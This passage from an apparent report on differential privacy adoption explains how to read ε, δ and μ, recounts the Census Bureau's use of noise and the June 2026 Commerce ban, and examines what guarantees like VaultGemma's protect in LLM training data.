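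All the interviewees had taken part in deployments, so the study shows what makes such projects hard but not why other organisations never started one. Panavas and colleagues recruited many participants through personal contacts. They asked mainly about charts and other visual aids, which may have made communication seem a larger part of the problem than it is.

Some participants in the DP Creator interviews also worried that they would be liable if a wrong setting exposed someone. Several trusted the algorithm but not their own choices. One researcher expected untrained colleagues to avoid the tool because a mistake could damage their careers. Some participants suggested that privacy officers or research ethics boards should make or review the riskiest choices, which would require training them first.

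In the US government, the main obstacle was that no federal authority had officially approved differential privacy for sensitive work, according to Khanna, McCormick and colleagues (2024) in *Position*. Security officers chose older methods that did have approval, even though these are easier to attack. Khanna and colleagues, who work for the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, also report that few programme managers had heard of differential privacy, and that it was hard to apply to large systems that publish many related figures.

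Khanna and colleagues also see gains that agencies had overlooked. An agency could release a more accurate medical model to doctors and a more private one to everyone else. Staff with lower security clearances could handle protected summaries of secret data, which would ease a shortage of cleared specialists. But the paper rests on its authors' experience and contains no interviews or data. Its claim that the guarantee cannot be attacked is also too strong, because a guarantee with a large ε may rule out very little.

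Approval is the obstacle that better software can do least to remove. NIST's guidelines of March 2025 help agencies judge a differential privacy guarantee, but they do not authorise its use for any particular purpose. The Commerce Department's ban of June 2026 applies to the Census Bureau, which had more experience with differential privacy than any other part of the government, so a lack of skill cannot explain the ban.

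### Why ε is hard to read

After the software test, Ngong and colleagues asked participants how strong the protection in their finished work was. All had used the same total budget, ε = 1.2. One expert called it a hard question and settled on "somewhat strong". Another thought ε should have been about 0.5 or lower. A novice thought the protection was very strong.

ε is easier to interpret as a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. Consider an attacker who wants to know whether a certain person's record is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the definition requires that any output be at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

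| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50 percent | Highest belief, starting from 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 percent | 0.11 percent |
| 1 | 73 percent | 0.27 percent |
| 2 | 88 percent | 0.73 percent |
| 5 | 99.3 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 | over 99.9 percent | 96 percent |

ε is misleading at first sight because it works as an exponent. Someone might reasonably assume that ε = 10 is five times as risky as ε = 2. In fact, it allows the odds to grow about 3,000 times as much. At ε = 2, an attacker who begins with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion must remain very doubtful, whereas at ε = 10 the same attacker can become nearly certain.

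The attacker's starting belief also matters, and ε does not measure it. If a dataset covers everyone in a country, the attacker already knows that each resident is in it, so the useful question is what a resident's record contains. The same limit applies to an attacker choosing between two possible versions of that record, provided the guarantee covers changing a record as well as adding or removing one.

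These figures are ceilings, and ε alone does not reveal how far below them a given procedure stays.

### How ε = 6 can be less private than ε = 8

The other parameter, δ, adds to the confusion. One DP Creator participant found ε manageable but said that δ "doesn't mean much to me". Many published guarantees depend on δ because a procedure that adds Gaussian noise has no single ε. For the same noise, a smaller δ requires a larger ε, and each pair correctly describes the procedure.

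*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing values of ε reported at different values of δ can make the more private procedure look worse. One procedure satisfies ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and another satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the second procedure's ε would be a little under 6. It adds more noise and protects people better, despite its larger published ε. Researchers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so values of ε from different projects are often not comparable.

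Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a different number, μ (mu), from a version of the definition called Gaussian differential privacy. μ is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker is given one value drawn from one of the curves and has to say which curve it came from. If the curves nearly coincide, the attacker can do little better than guess. A procedure satisfies the definition with parameter μ if telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling which curve the value came from.

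For Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A count with noise of standard deviation 2 has a μ of 0.5. In the example above, μ is 1.31 for the procedure at ε = 6 and 1.26 for the one at ε = 8, so μ ranks them correctly.

The number μ also fixes the attacker's best possible performance at every level of caution. If an attacker wrongly flags a share α of the people who are not in the data, the share of actual members it misses is at least

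Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. From this formula one can work out the attacker's highest possible advantage, or its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The table compares that figure with the limit that follows from ε alone.

| Guarantee for Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Highest advantage implied by ε alone | Highest advantage implied by μ |
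|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 0.50 | 76 points | 20 points |
| ε = 4 | 0.92 | 96 points | 35 points |
| ε = 10 | 2.00 | over 99.9 points | 68 points |

The difference is also large for trained models. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attacker who wrongly flags 10 percent of examples outside the training set could correctly flag up to 99.95 percent of those in it. The exact calculation lowers that limit to 61 percent. This greatly weakens the objection that ε = 8 permits almost perfect attacks, but the protection is still not strong, because the model's μ of 1.57 allows an advantage of about 57 points.

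Better reporting doesn't have to take much computation. An earlier analysis of the 2020 census algorithm took more than nine hours on 96 processors. Gomez and colleagues did the equivalent calculation on a laptop in a few seconds and found a μ of about 2.7. That value permits an attacker an advantage of up to 82 points, so clearer reporting can also show that a privacy guarantee is weak.

Gaussian differential privacy does not suit every method. Some procedures have a proof for only one pair of ε and δ, which is not enough to derive a useful μ. It is also a poor fit for randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a random answer. It is usually a close fit for DP-SGD. With at least 400 training steps and a noise level σ of 2 or more, reporting μ overstates the attacker's highest advantage by at most two points.

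Gomez and colleagues recommend μ for regulators as well as researchers, but they offer no evidence that regulators would understand it. An official who cannot interpret ε = 8 may not be able to interpret μ = 1.57 either. The attack rates that follow from μ are easier to understand, and developers could publish those directly, though they would still have to state the privacy unit.

### Whether choosing ε is the real obstacle

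Even a clear number leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Kulynych describes the ceiling of about 10 in machine learning as an informal convention. The designers of DP Creator instead tied the number to a university's existing security levels. For information whose disclosure could materially harm someone, the tool suggests ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Sarathy and colleagues find such settings reasonable but say specialists have reached no consensus.

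One argument, made in November 2025, is that choosing ε is not the real obstacle to adoption. Sarathy and colleagues had already argued, more mildly, that ε gets most of the attention but is only one of several choices users must make. Users must also decide whether the dataset is suitable, say how the sample was drawn, set ranges, and divide the privacy budget among the statistics they want.

The usability studies largely support this. Ngong and colleagues chose the total ε for their participants, who still struggled with sensitivity, documentation and error messages. The companies that Garrido and colleagues visited had not yet reached the stage of choosing a value. Their analysts worried about flawed data and about being unable to see the raw records, and a rule for setting ε would address neither problem.

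The argument is weaker where someone has to approve a release. A security officer who signs off on a system accepts a particular level of risk, and a conventional value helps only if that officer's superiors accept the convention. An organisation cannot avoid the question by picking a very small ε, because the noise may then make the results useless. So ε does not seem to be why analysts fail when using the software, but it could still stop a project later. No study has followed abandoned projects to find out how often that happens.

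A record of what others have done could make approval easier. In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry", where organisations would disclose and explain the epsilon values they chose. Researchers have since tested a 21-entry public registry of deployments with 16 practitioners.

A list of ε values alone would mislead, so it makes sense to describe whole deployments. LinkedIn sets a budget for each analyst each month and Apple sets one for each day, and neither can be compared with a single budget that covers a person's data for all time. A useful entry has to give δ, the privacy unit, the period covered and the limits on each contribution, as well as ε.

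A test with 16 people can show whether practitioners find such entries helpful, but not whether the entries will lead more organisations to adopt differential privacy. The entries could also set a bad precedent. If most report large privacy budgets, the next organisation may treat a large budget as normal without asking whether it protects anyone.

### What this view implies for AI developers

None of the usability studies examined the training of large AI models, so what follows is an inference. If difficulty is the main obstacle, adoption should grow as tools and reporting improve. It should start with the large AI laboratories, where a few specialists can set up a training run for the whole company. The mistakes analysts made in an hour-long test should matter much less there. Developers can already compute a μ for DP-SGD in seconds, and faster software for private training has begun to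 appear.

Smaller companies should follow once they can buy a packaged service that sets the clipping threshold, does the privacy accounting and explains the result. They would probably begin by adapting existing models to customer records, where they know which customer each record belongs to. Published guarantees should also become easier to read, with attack rates and a clearly stated privacy unit next to ε.

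The AI laboratories are a good test of this explanation because they have the least trouble with the mathematics. Small companies may avoid differential privacy because they lack expertise, but if laboratories with their own privacy researchers keep training their main models without its guarantees even as the tools improve, difficulty cannot be the main reason.

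## The view that those who decide had little reason to want it

An organisation with the skill to use differential privacy may still avoid it if the people whose data it would protect are not the people the organisation has to please. On this view, adoption depends on who benefits from the added noise, who loses from it and who decides whether to use it.

Differential privacy benefits the people in the data, but they cannot see the benefit. A patient does not notice when noise in a published table protects her record. She rarely notices when an exact table exposes it either, because whoever works out her diagnosis has no reason to tell her, and she could hardly trace the leak to one table among thousands. This makes privacy protection what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Sellers of such products have little reason to provide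 quality, because buyers would trust a cheap imitation just as much.

Analysts bear the loss of accuracy, and they notice it at once. Counts for small groups rise or fall for no real reason, and two tables that should agree do not. Differential privacy makes the error unusually easy to see, because an organisation that uses it can publish exactly how much noise it added. Older methods hid the error. For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau swapped some households' records between places and kept the rate secret, so users could not measure the error and mostly ignored it.

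The organisation that decides whether to use differential privacy answers to the analysts, who are usually its employees, its customers or the public users who justify its funding. The people whose data it holds are seldom represented in the decision. One company that Garrido and colleagues interviewed rejected differential privacy because it would cost more than doing nothing, which was reasonable from the company's point of view.

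If this view is right, organisations will adopt differential privacy only when a law, a court or a paying customer requires it, and will otherwise prefer protections that look good and cost little. The view's weakest step is the assumption that analysts lose from the added noise. They do if they would otherwise have exact data, but they too gain if they would otherwise have less data or none.

### A dispute over electricity records

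Smart meters record a household's electricity use through the day, which can reveal when people are at home. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, held a legal proceeding to decide who else should have access to these records. Local governments, researchers, and state and federal agencies were interested in access. A team of privacy experts, including Cynthia Dwork and Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed differential privacy for the uses it suited.

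The judge and the other parties at first responded warmly. The opposition came from researchers who already worked with raw meter data and feared that the proposal would hinder their work. The experts removed those researchers' project from the proposal, but the researchers kept lobbying against it and filed a critical comment so late that the experts could not reply. In 2014, the judge's proposed decision did not recommend differential privacy for any use. It also left several applicants with essentially no data, including a consumer group. That group needed only aggregate usage statistics, which differential privacy could have supplied without much engineering work.

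This account comes from an expert on the losing side. He blames the defeat on the team's failure to handle the politics and suggests that paid professionals would have done better than volunteers. He also thinks the late comment showed a serious misunderstanding of differential privacy, so ignorance may have mattered as much as interests.

The case supports the incentive argument but complicates it. Households did have advocates involved, and there were analysts on both sides, though those who stood to lose from the proposal were better organised than those who stood to gain. The researchers had the raw data, so the proposal could only hurt them. The consumer group could only benefit because it had no data, but it first backed a makeshift method of its own and supported the proposal late.

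### Whether people value the protection

The incentive argument can hold even if people care about privacy, and surveys suggest they do. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people about sharing salary or medical information. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy prevents, and were more willing to share when such leaks were less likely.

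The same surveys tested descriptions of differential privacy like those that companies and agencies give the public. The descriptions shaped people's expectations haphazardly and could mislead them about a particular system. For example, noise added on a phone hides the data from the company that collects it, but noise added on the company's server does not. Someone who learns only that a product "uses differential privacy" cannot tell which protection it offers.

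*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments about a health app. People understood differential privacy better when they read what it meant for them than when they read how it worked. After reading what it meant for them, they were more willing to share their data if the noise was added before they sent it, which is the stronger protection.

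In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) explained ε to some of their 963 respondents. The explanations that worked best gave the odds of an observer reaching a certain conclusion if the person shared their data and if they did not. People told about ε were more willing to share than people who read a standard description that left it out, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened.

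So people can respond sensibly to the strength of a guarantee if someone explains it. But respondents were answering about imagined situations, where they gave up nothing by being cautious, so their answers do not show that anyone would pay more or change provider. In practice, few organisations publish ε where their users will see it. An organisation that offers ε = 14 can therefore advertise in the same words as one that offers ε = 1, and users will trust its weaker guarantee just as much. In the US census, people cannot respond by withholding their data either, because the law requires them to answer.

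### Why the Census Bureau adopted it

The Census Bureau is the hardest test of all three explanations. It had expert staff and published its privacy budget. Title 13, the law that governs the bureau, forbids it to publish anything that would identify a respondent, and employees who disclose answers can go to prison.

The Bureau turned to differential privacy after its researchers tried to reconstruct people's records from its own published figures. For example, a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes data, might have three residents. One table lists a man of 70, a woman of 70 and a woman of 30. Another lists two white people of 70 and one Black person of 30. Neither table links sex to race, but only one set of records fits both, so the 30-year-old woman must be Black. Anyone who knows from a commercial mailing list that a woman of about 30 lives on that block can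 then work out her race.

The researchers did this for the whole country with tables from the 2010 census. In the first experiment, 46 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real one exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The researchers then linked the records to commercial files and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

The demographers Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) replied in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that most of these matches would have happened by chance. In a block with several hundred residents, an invented record of a 35-year-old woman will often match a real resident, and if nearly everyone there is white, guessing her race is easy too. They likened the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

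That criticism of the first experiment was fair, but it does not refute the later work. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker using only 34 published tables could verify that every reconstructed record was correct in 70 percent of blocks, which held 97 million people. In such blocks, 3.4 million people stood out from their neighbours and had a race or ethnicity other than the most common one there. An attacker could infer these people's answers with 95 percent accuracy. Chance cannot explain this, because someone who guessed the block's most common answer would be wrong about all of them.

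Critics could still say that the harm was slight, because the attacker must already know a person's name, address, age and sex, and learns only their race and ethnicity. The Bureau interpreted the law as forbidding that disclosure.

Several methods could have blocked the attack. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the others did, and that mathematical elegance had little to do with it. The Bureau's final privacy budget fits his account. Test data from 2020 used a total ε of 4.5, and data users complained that the results were too inaccurate. The next version, in April 2021, used 12.2. For the final redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau chose 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for housing. Taken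 alone, an ε of 19.61 would let an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 330 million, and even the tighter limit that Gomez and colleagues calculated is weak.

The legal duty was therefore enough to bring about adoption but not to keep ε small, and each increase in ε followed pressure from people who used the data.

### What the noise did to the figures

The Bureau published state populations exactly, because they determine how many seats each state has in Congress. It added noise to the counts for counties, neighbourhoods and blocks. A program then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones.

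The adjustment introduced its own errors. If ten empty blocks receive noise, about half of the results fall below zero and the program has to raise them to zero. The blocks above zero keep some of their imaginary residents, so the program must remove the same number of people from fuller blocks to keep the town's total correct. Small groups therefore tend to grow and large ones to shrink. The published data also contained absurdities, such as blocks inhabited only by children. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks because the errors partly cancel in larger areas.

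Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested the April version of the data for redistricting and found that it tended to undercount racially mixed areas. They also warned that the noise would prevent states from making districts exactly equal in population. The Bureau raised the privacy budget again after that version. *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) compared the final 2020 method with the swapping used for earlier censuses and found similar accuracy overall. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other census errors, such as missed or double-counted people, but they could be substantial for places with few residents.

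Even if the overall damage was similar, the reaction differed partly because swapping had left the total population of each block unchanged, so the figure that users checked first was always the one actually collected. The other reason is that the inaccuracies became more transparent and so, as Desfontaines puts it, "impossible to ignore". He adds that some demographers and political operatives had been reconstructing individual records themselves and could no longer do so. He calls the political use an open secret, which is weaker evidence than a documented case.

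Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, arguing that the state was entitled to accurate figures for its districts. In June, a three-judge court refused to block the method, and Alabama later dropped the case. States then drew their maps with the noisy data.

The dispute between demographers and the Bureau's defenders was partly about how to weigh confidentiality against accuracy. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by independent experts, treats confidentiality as "an important but not overriding objective" and stresses that many small local governments have no other reliable source of data. The Bureau's defenders replied that the law does not let it trade confidentiality away. Both sides expected to keep arguing about how much noise to add and where, and the Bureau had started to work on those questions for the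 2030 census.

A working group of Census Bureau specialists drew up seven criteria for judging data protection methods and applied them to ten, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and differential privacy. According to the Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the group agreed that formally private noise was the best way to protect the population counts of blocks. The Bureau's policy committee accepted this and kept state totals exact. The announcement is now marked as out of date.

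### The order of June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26, signed by the Secretary of Commerce, defines the noise infusion it bans as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Coarsening, which means publishing less detail, is "the preferred category" of method. The agencies may use suppression, which means withholding values, only when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

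The Department of Commerce also included a clause that the policy must not conflict with any law, so the agencies still have to meet their full duty of confidentiality, but with fewer methods.

The ban has some gaps. Outside researchers who use the Bureau's secure data centres may still protect their results with noise, and so may Bureau employees who publish working papers under their own names. Bureau leaders said at a statisticians' conference in August that some random methods also remain legal if they leave the underlying records intact. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) lists probabilistic rounding as one such method, in which a count of 106 might appear as either 105 or 110. This rounding does not provide a useful differential privacy guarantee. In the usual version, a count of 105 always stays at 105 and a count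 of 106 becomes 110 one time in five. Someone who sees 110 can rule out a true count of 105, so the guarantee would need a δ of 0.2, which is far too large.

#### The department's reasons

The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, argued that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", including where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not reply to a request for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Bureau leaders told the August conference that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They said that how to balance detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question, and that policy now puts accuracy first. They added that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal statistics, had repeatedly raised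 concerns. Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, report that the officials offered anecdotes but no systematic evidence.

Some users did distrust the figures. FLAF's *2030 Census Comment* complains that the Bureau had scrambled the redistricting data and left states to draw districts with "essentially fictitious population and demographic data". FLAF is an advocacy group, and the accuracy studies do not support so strong a description, but the complaint shows how people can react when an agency says publicly that it has added noise.

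Comparing rounding to the nearest 5 with adding Laplace noise at ε = 1 casts doubt on the claim that coarsening is more accurate.

| | Rounding to the nearest 5 | Laplace noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Errors larger than 2 | Never | About 14 percent of the time |
| What an attacker who knows everyone else's answer can learn | Sometimes the last person's answer, with certainty | Never enough to raise the odds more than 2.7 times |

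The typical error is the same, but rounding to the nearest 5 guarantees that the error never exceeds 2, which is easy to explain to a user. But suppose an attacker knows that 102 other people in a group have some condition and wants to know about one more. A published figure of 100 would reveal that the person does not have it, and 105 would reveal that they do. Rounding to the nearest 100 would make such exposure much rarer, but the standard deviation of the error would rise to about 29. Few real attackers know that much about a group. However, reconstruction works by combining many tables, so a Bureau that relies on rounding has to work out which combinations are dangerous.

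Suppression has a similar problem. If a table gives a county's total and the figures for all but one of its towns, readers can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency must withhold a second figure to protect the first. Abowd and colleagues tested partial forms of suppression on census tables and found that the ones that gave some protection against reconstruction made the data useless for redistricting.

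#### The objections

Most organised data users opposed the order. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that it will mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. The association notes that even critics of the 2020 method expressed deep concern about the order. In 2021 those critics were comparing noisy figures with the more exact-looking ones they were used to, but in 2026 the alternative was that they might not get some figures at all. The association expects that even county figures may be hard to publish for counties with fewer than 4,000 residents, of which Kansas has 33.

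Other objections concern the procedure. In *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families objects that the department allowed no public comment and overrode its own agencies' technical judgement, which it believes is unprecedented. At the August conference, several speakers accepted that putting accuracy first is a legitimate policy choice but said experts should choose the method. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren also questioned the evidence and the lack of consultation.

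Critics also suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that groups linked to two senior White House officials had long campaigned against the Bureau's methods. One of them, America First Legal, sued in 2025 over differential privacy and other techniques used in the 2020 census. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* shows that by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dispute was about imputation, the practice of estimating residents whom census takers could not reach. Opponents of the noise therefore failed to stop it in court, but later got what they wanted through an internal order.

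Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked planning documents that give the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. In September the Bureau formally proposed to drop the questions on race and ethnicity and to leave many immigrants out of the count used to divide seats in Congress. The official reasons were fidelity to the Constitution and efficiency. Bureau leaders denied that the noise ban had a political purpose, and the public evidence does not establish whether it did.

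### What has happened to the data

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, which collects data on income, housing, work and other topics from a sample of households. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) left open the release date of the survey's one-year figures for 2025 while it looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, sent the Secretary of Commerce a letter about the delay. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Counties and the National Association of Home Builders. In it, they defended the Bureau's methods but asked only for timely data, not for the order to be withdrawn.

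The Census Bureau (2026) then scheduled the figures for 29 October, with the same population thresholds as in earlier years, 65,000 for the main tables and 20,000 for a simpler set. Areas that large are comparatively easy to protect, while the survey's five-year figures are harder because they cover small towns and neighbourhoods. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027.

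That edition will show only part of the order's effect. Four of its five years of data already have the old protections, and the Census Bureau may keep using files that contain noise as long as it adds no more. The first five-year edition entirely without noise will be the one ending in 2029. Users will therefore lose detail gradually, which may weaken the protest.

The Bureau has had to replace its research plan for the 2030 census. It plans to publish test data in mid-2027 and had earlier committed to making all major decisions on disclosure avoidance by the end of a 2028 rehearsal. The last redistricting data without any noise came from the 1980 census. They had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures only for some areas. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects most mapmakers to find coarsened data unusable.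 A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the Bureau would have lost years of preparation.

As a notable exception, the Bureau still adds noise to its statistics on jobs and commuting, which draw on unemployment insurance records that belong to the states. Unlike census respondents, 12 states have agreements with the Bureau that require noise infusion, and the Bureau will continue it there until it has renegotiated them.

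### How the three explanations fare

The ban gives little support to the view that differential privacy does not fit ordinary data, because few datasets suit the method better than a census. The final ε of 19.61 supports that view more strongly, because even with census data the Bureau could not provide both the local detail users wanted and a strong formal guarantee, and it accepted a weaker guarantee.

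The Bureau did not lack skill either, but the difficulty of explaining the result mattered, at least as an official reason. Officials said that users could not understand the noise, and an agency struggles to answer a phrase like "essentially fictitious" with a table of privacy budgets. But the order also bans swapping, which had drawn far less protest, so poor communication of differential privacy is at most part of the reason for the order.

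The incentive argument is the strongest explanation, though not in its simplest form. It explains why ε rose as users complained, and why a method with visible errors met more resistance than one with hidden errors. But by 2026 most organised data users were defending the use of noise, and the ban went ahead anyway. The department was answering to the White House and political allies more than to analysts. The case supports a broader claim, that a guarantee lasts only while someone with power over the decision wants it.

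Title 13 requires confidentiality but does not specify a method. The Bureau's own experts chose differential privacy when they were the ones deciding how to comply. The department later took over that decision and banned differential privacy. Because the law allowed either choice, the acting director could tell the August conference that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed. Respondents will probably be the last to find out if coarsening later proves unsafe.

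### What this view implies for AI developers

The smart-meter and census disputes were not about AI training, so the implications for it are again an inference. Most of the premises carry over easily. People whose words are in the training data cannot see whether a model has memorised them, but developers see any loss of capability in their test scores, as do customers who compare models. If the incentive view is right, developers will not train their main models with provable protection unless a buyer, a court or a law requires it, however good the tools become. They may still release small private models for research or reputation, since these do not detract from the products they sell.

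The census suggests that a general legal duty to keep personal data confidential would not be enough. Unless the law named a method or a standard of proof, developers could choose filters and deletion of duplicates, much as the department chose rounding. The law would have to specify a guarantee that someone could check.

This view also gives some reason for hope. The consumer group in California and the census users of 2026 had reason to want noise because they would otherwise have had to go without data. AI developers may be in the same position with hospital records, bank transactions or private messages, if the people who control those data will release them only under a guarantee. Those people have bargaining power, as the 12 states did, but the writers of public web pages do not. If a developer voluntarily accepted a clear loss of capability in its leading model to protect those writers,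 that would be strong evidence that this view is wrong.

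## Whom a guarantee would protect in text gathered from the web

A census form describes one household, so the Census Bureau knew which records a guarantee had to cover. Web text isn't divided by person or household. One news story may name thirty people, and one woman's address may appear in a directory, a court filing and a forum post by her former husband. A developer training on this text with differential privacy must still choose a privacy unit. People who think the guarantee does not fit ordinary data expect that no available choice will protect people well. Those who hold the other two views believe a usable unit exists and developers have lacked either the skill or the motive to use it.

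### The available units

| Privacy unit | What the guarantee hides | What the developer must know | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words | A marked item, such as a phone number | Which words are sensitive | Whatever the marking missed |
| Token sequence | One stretch of text of fixed length | Nothing beyond the text | Anything that recurs in other sequences |
| Document | One page or file | Where each document begins and ends | Facts repeated on other pages |
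| Author | Everything one account wrote | Which account wrote each text | What others wrote about the author |
| Person mentioned | Every passage about one person | Whom each passage concerns, even if it gives no name | Little, if the records are right |
| Organisation | Everything one hospital or company supplied | Who supplied each text | Facts that other suppliers also hold |

Developers use guarantees for token sequences because only these require no knowledge beyond the text itself. A guarantee for each person would require unique and stable identifiers for everyone connected with each example. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, this is "essentially never the case in practice". In *Five things privacy experts know about AI* (2025), Desfontaines calls the task "fundamentally impossible" for the open web.

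Some researchers have instead made the protected unit smaller. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) concentrates the noise on sensitive tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads), because most tokens reveal nothing private. This preserves more of the model's ability, but it requires finding the sensitive tokens first. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) notes the same requirement for an earlier method of this kind. Software can find a phone number in its usual format, but it is much less likely to detect one spelled out in words or a hint about an illness.

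### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

VaultGemma, a Google language model trained with differential privacy, protects each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence.

The protection a web page gets depends on how the team prepared the data. The team sampled documents from many sources, some more heavily than others, so one document could enter the training data up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources. It then packed short documents together and cut long ones into pieces. Any two identical sequences that resulted count as separate units under the guarantee.

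A short page that appears once in the training data therefore has the full protection of ε = 2. If it appears seven times, the bound for all its copies together is ε = 14. A 5,000-word article can reach the same total without being repeated, because it fills about seven sequences and may mention its subject's illness in each one.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), two of the model's developers, explain the guarantee in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*. They write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better where the data clearly map to users. Their account is candid, but the first claim is a little too strong for facts that are easy to guess, because at ε = 2 an attacker who starts at even odds can still become fairly confident.

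In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly for 7.6 percent of the passages, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. Google's own test had used about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data and found no memorisation. Both results are plausible, because a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs rarely.

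Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages Google had used or how often. Gemma 2 2B is also about twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models memorise more, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the noise helped. They also obtained details of real people in response to 2 of 200 simple prompts. They confirmed these details through web searches but could not tell whether the model had memorised them.

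### A secret in ten sequences

The definition does give a bound for repeated information. Imagine removing the sequences that contain a secret one at a time. Each removal can change the odds of an output by a factor of e^ε and adds another allowance for failure, which the later steps magnify. In the standard formula, which Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, repeat, a guarantee for one unit becomes, for k units together,

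total ε = kε, and total δ = k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ

For ten of VaultGemma's sequences, the total ε is 20 and the total δ is 10 · e^18 · 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.07. That ε allows an output to become 485 million times as likely, and that δ allows a further 7 percent chance that the guarantee fails outright.

Adding the allowances step by step gives a smaller total, δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which is about 0.008 for ten sequences. The next table applies this formula to the earlier example of a random nine-digit number.

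| Sequences that contain the number | Total ε | Total δ | Highest chance of producing it in one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 in a billion |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 49 percent |

At thirteen sequences the total δ exceeds 1, and the bound no longer rules out anything.

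Tighter accounting may improve these figures, perhaps by a lot, because the formula has to hold for every procedure with the stated ε and δ, including ones much worse than DP-SGD. VaultGemma's training batches each held about 518,000 of roughly 13 billion sequences, so ten given sequences would almost never appear in the same batch. A calculation that used this fact and the actual noise could give a much smaller privacy loss, but the team published a figure only for single sequences.

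Without such details there is less to gain. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact limit on an attacker's advantage for repeated copies when δ is zero. With two copies at ε = 1, the limit is 63 points, compared with 76 under the usual conversion. With ten copies at ε = 2, it is still above 99.99 points.

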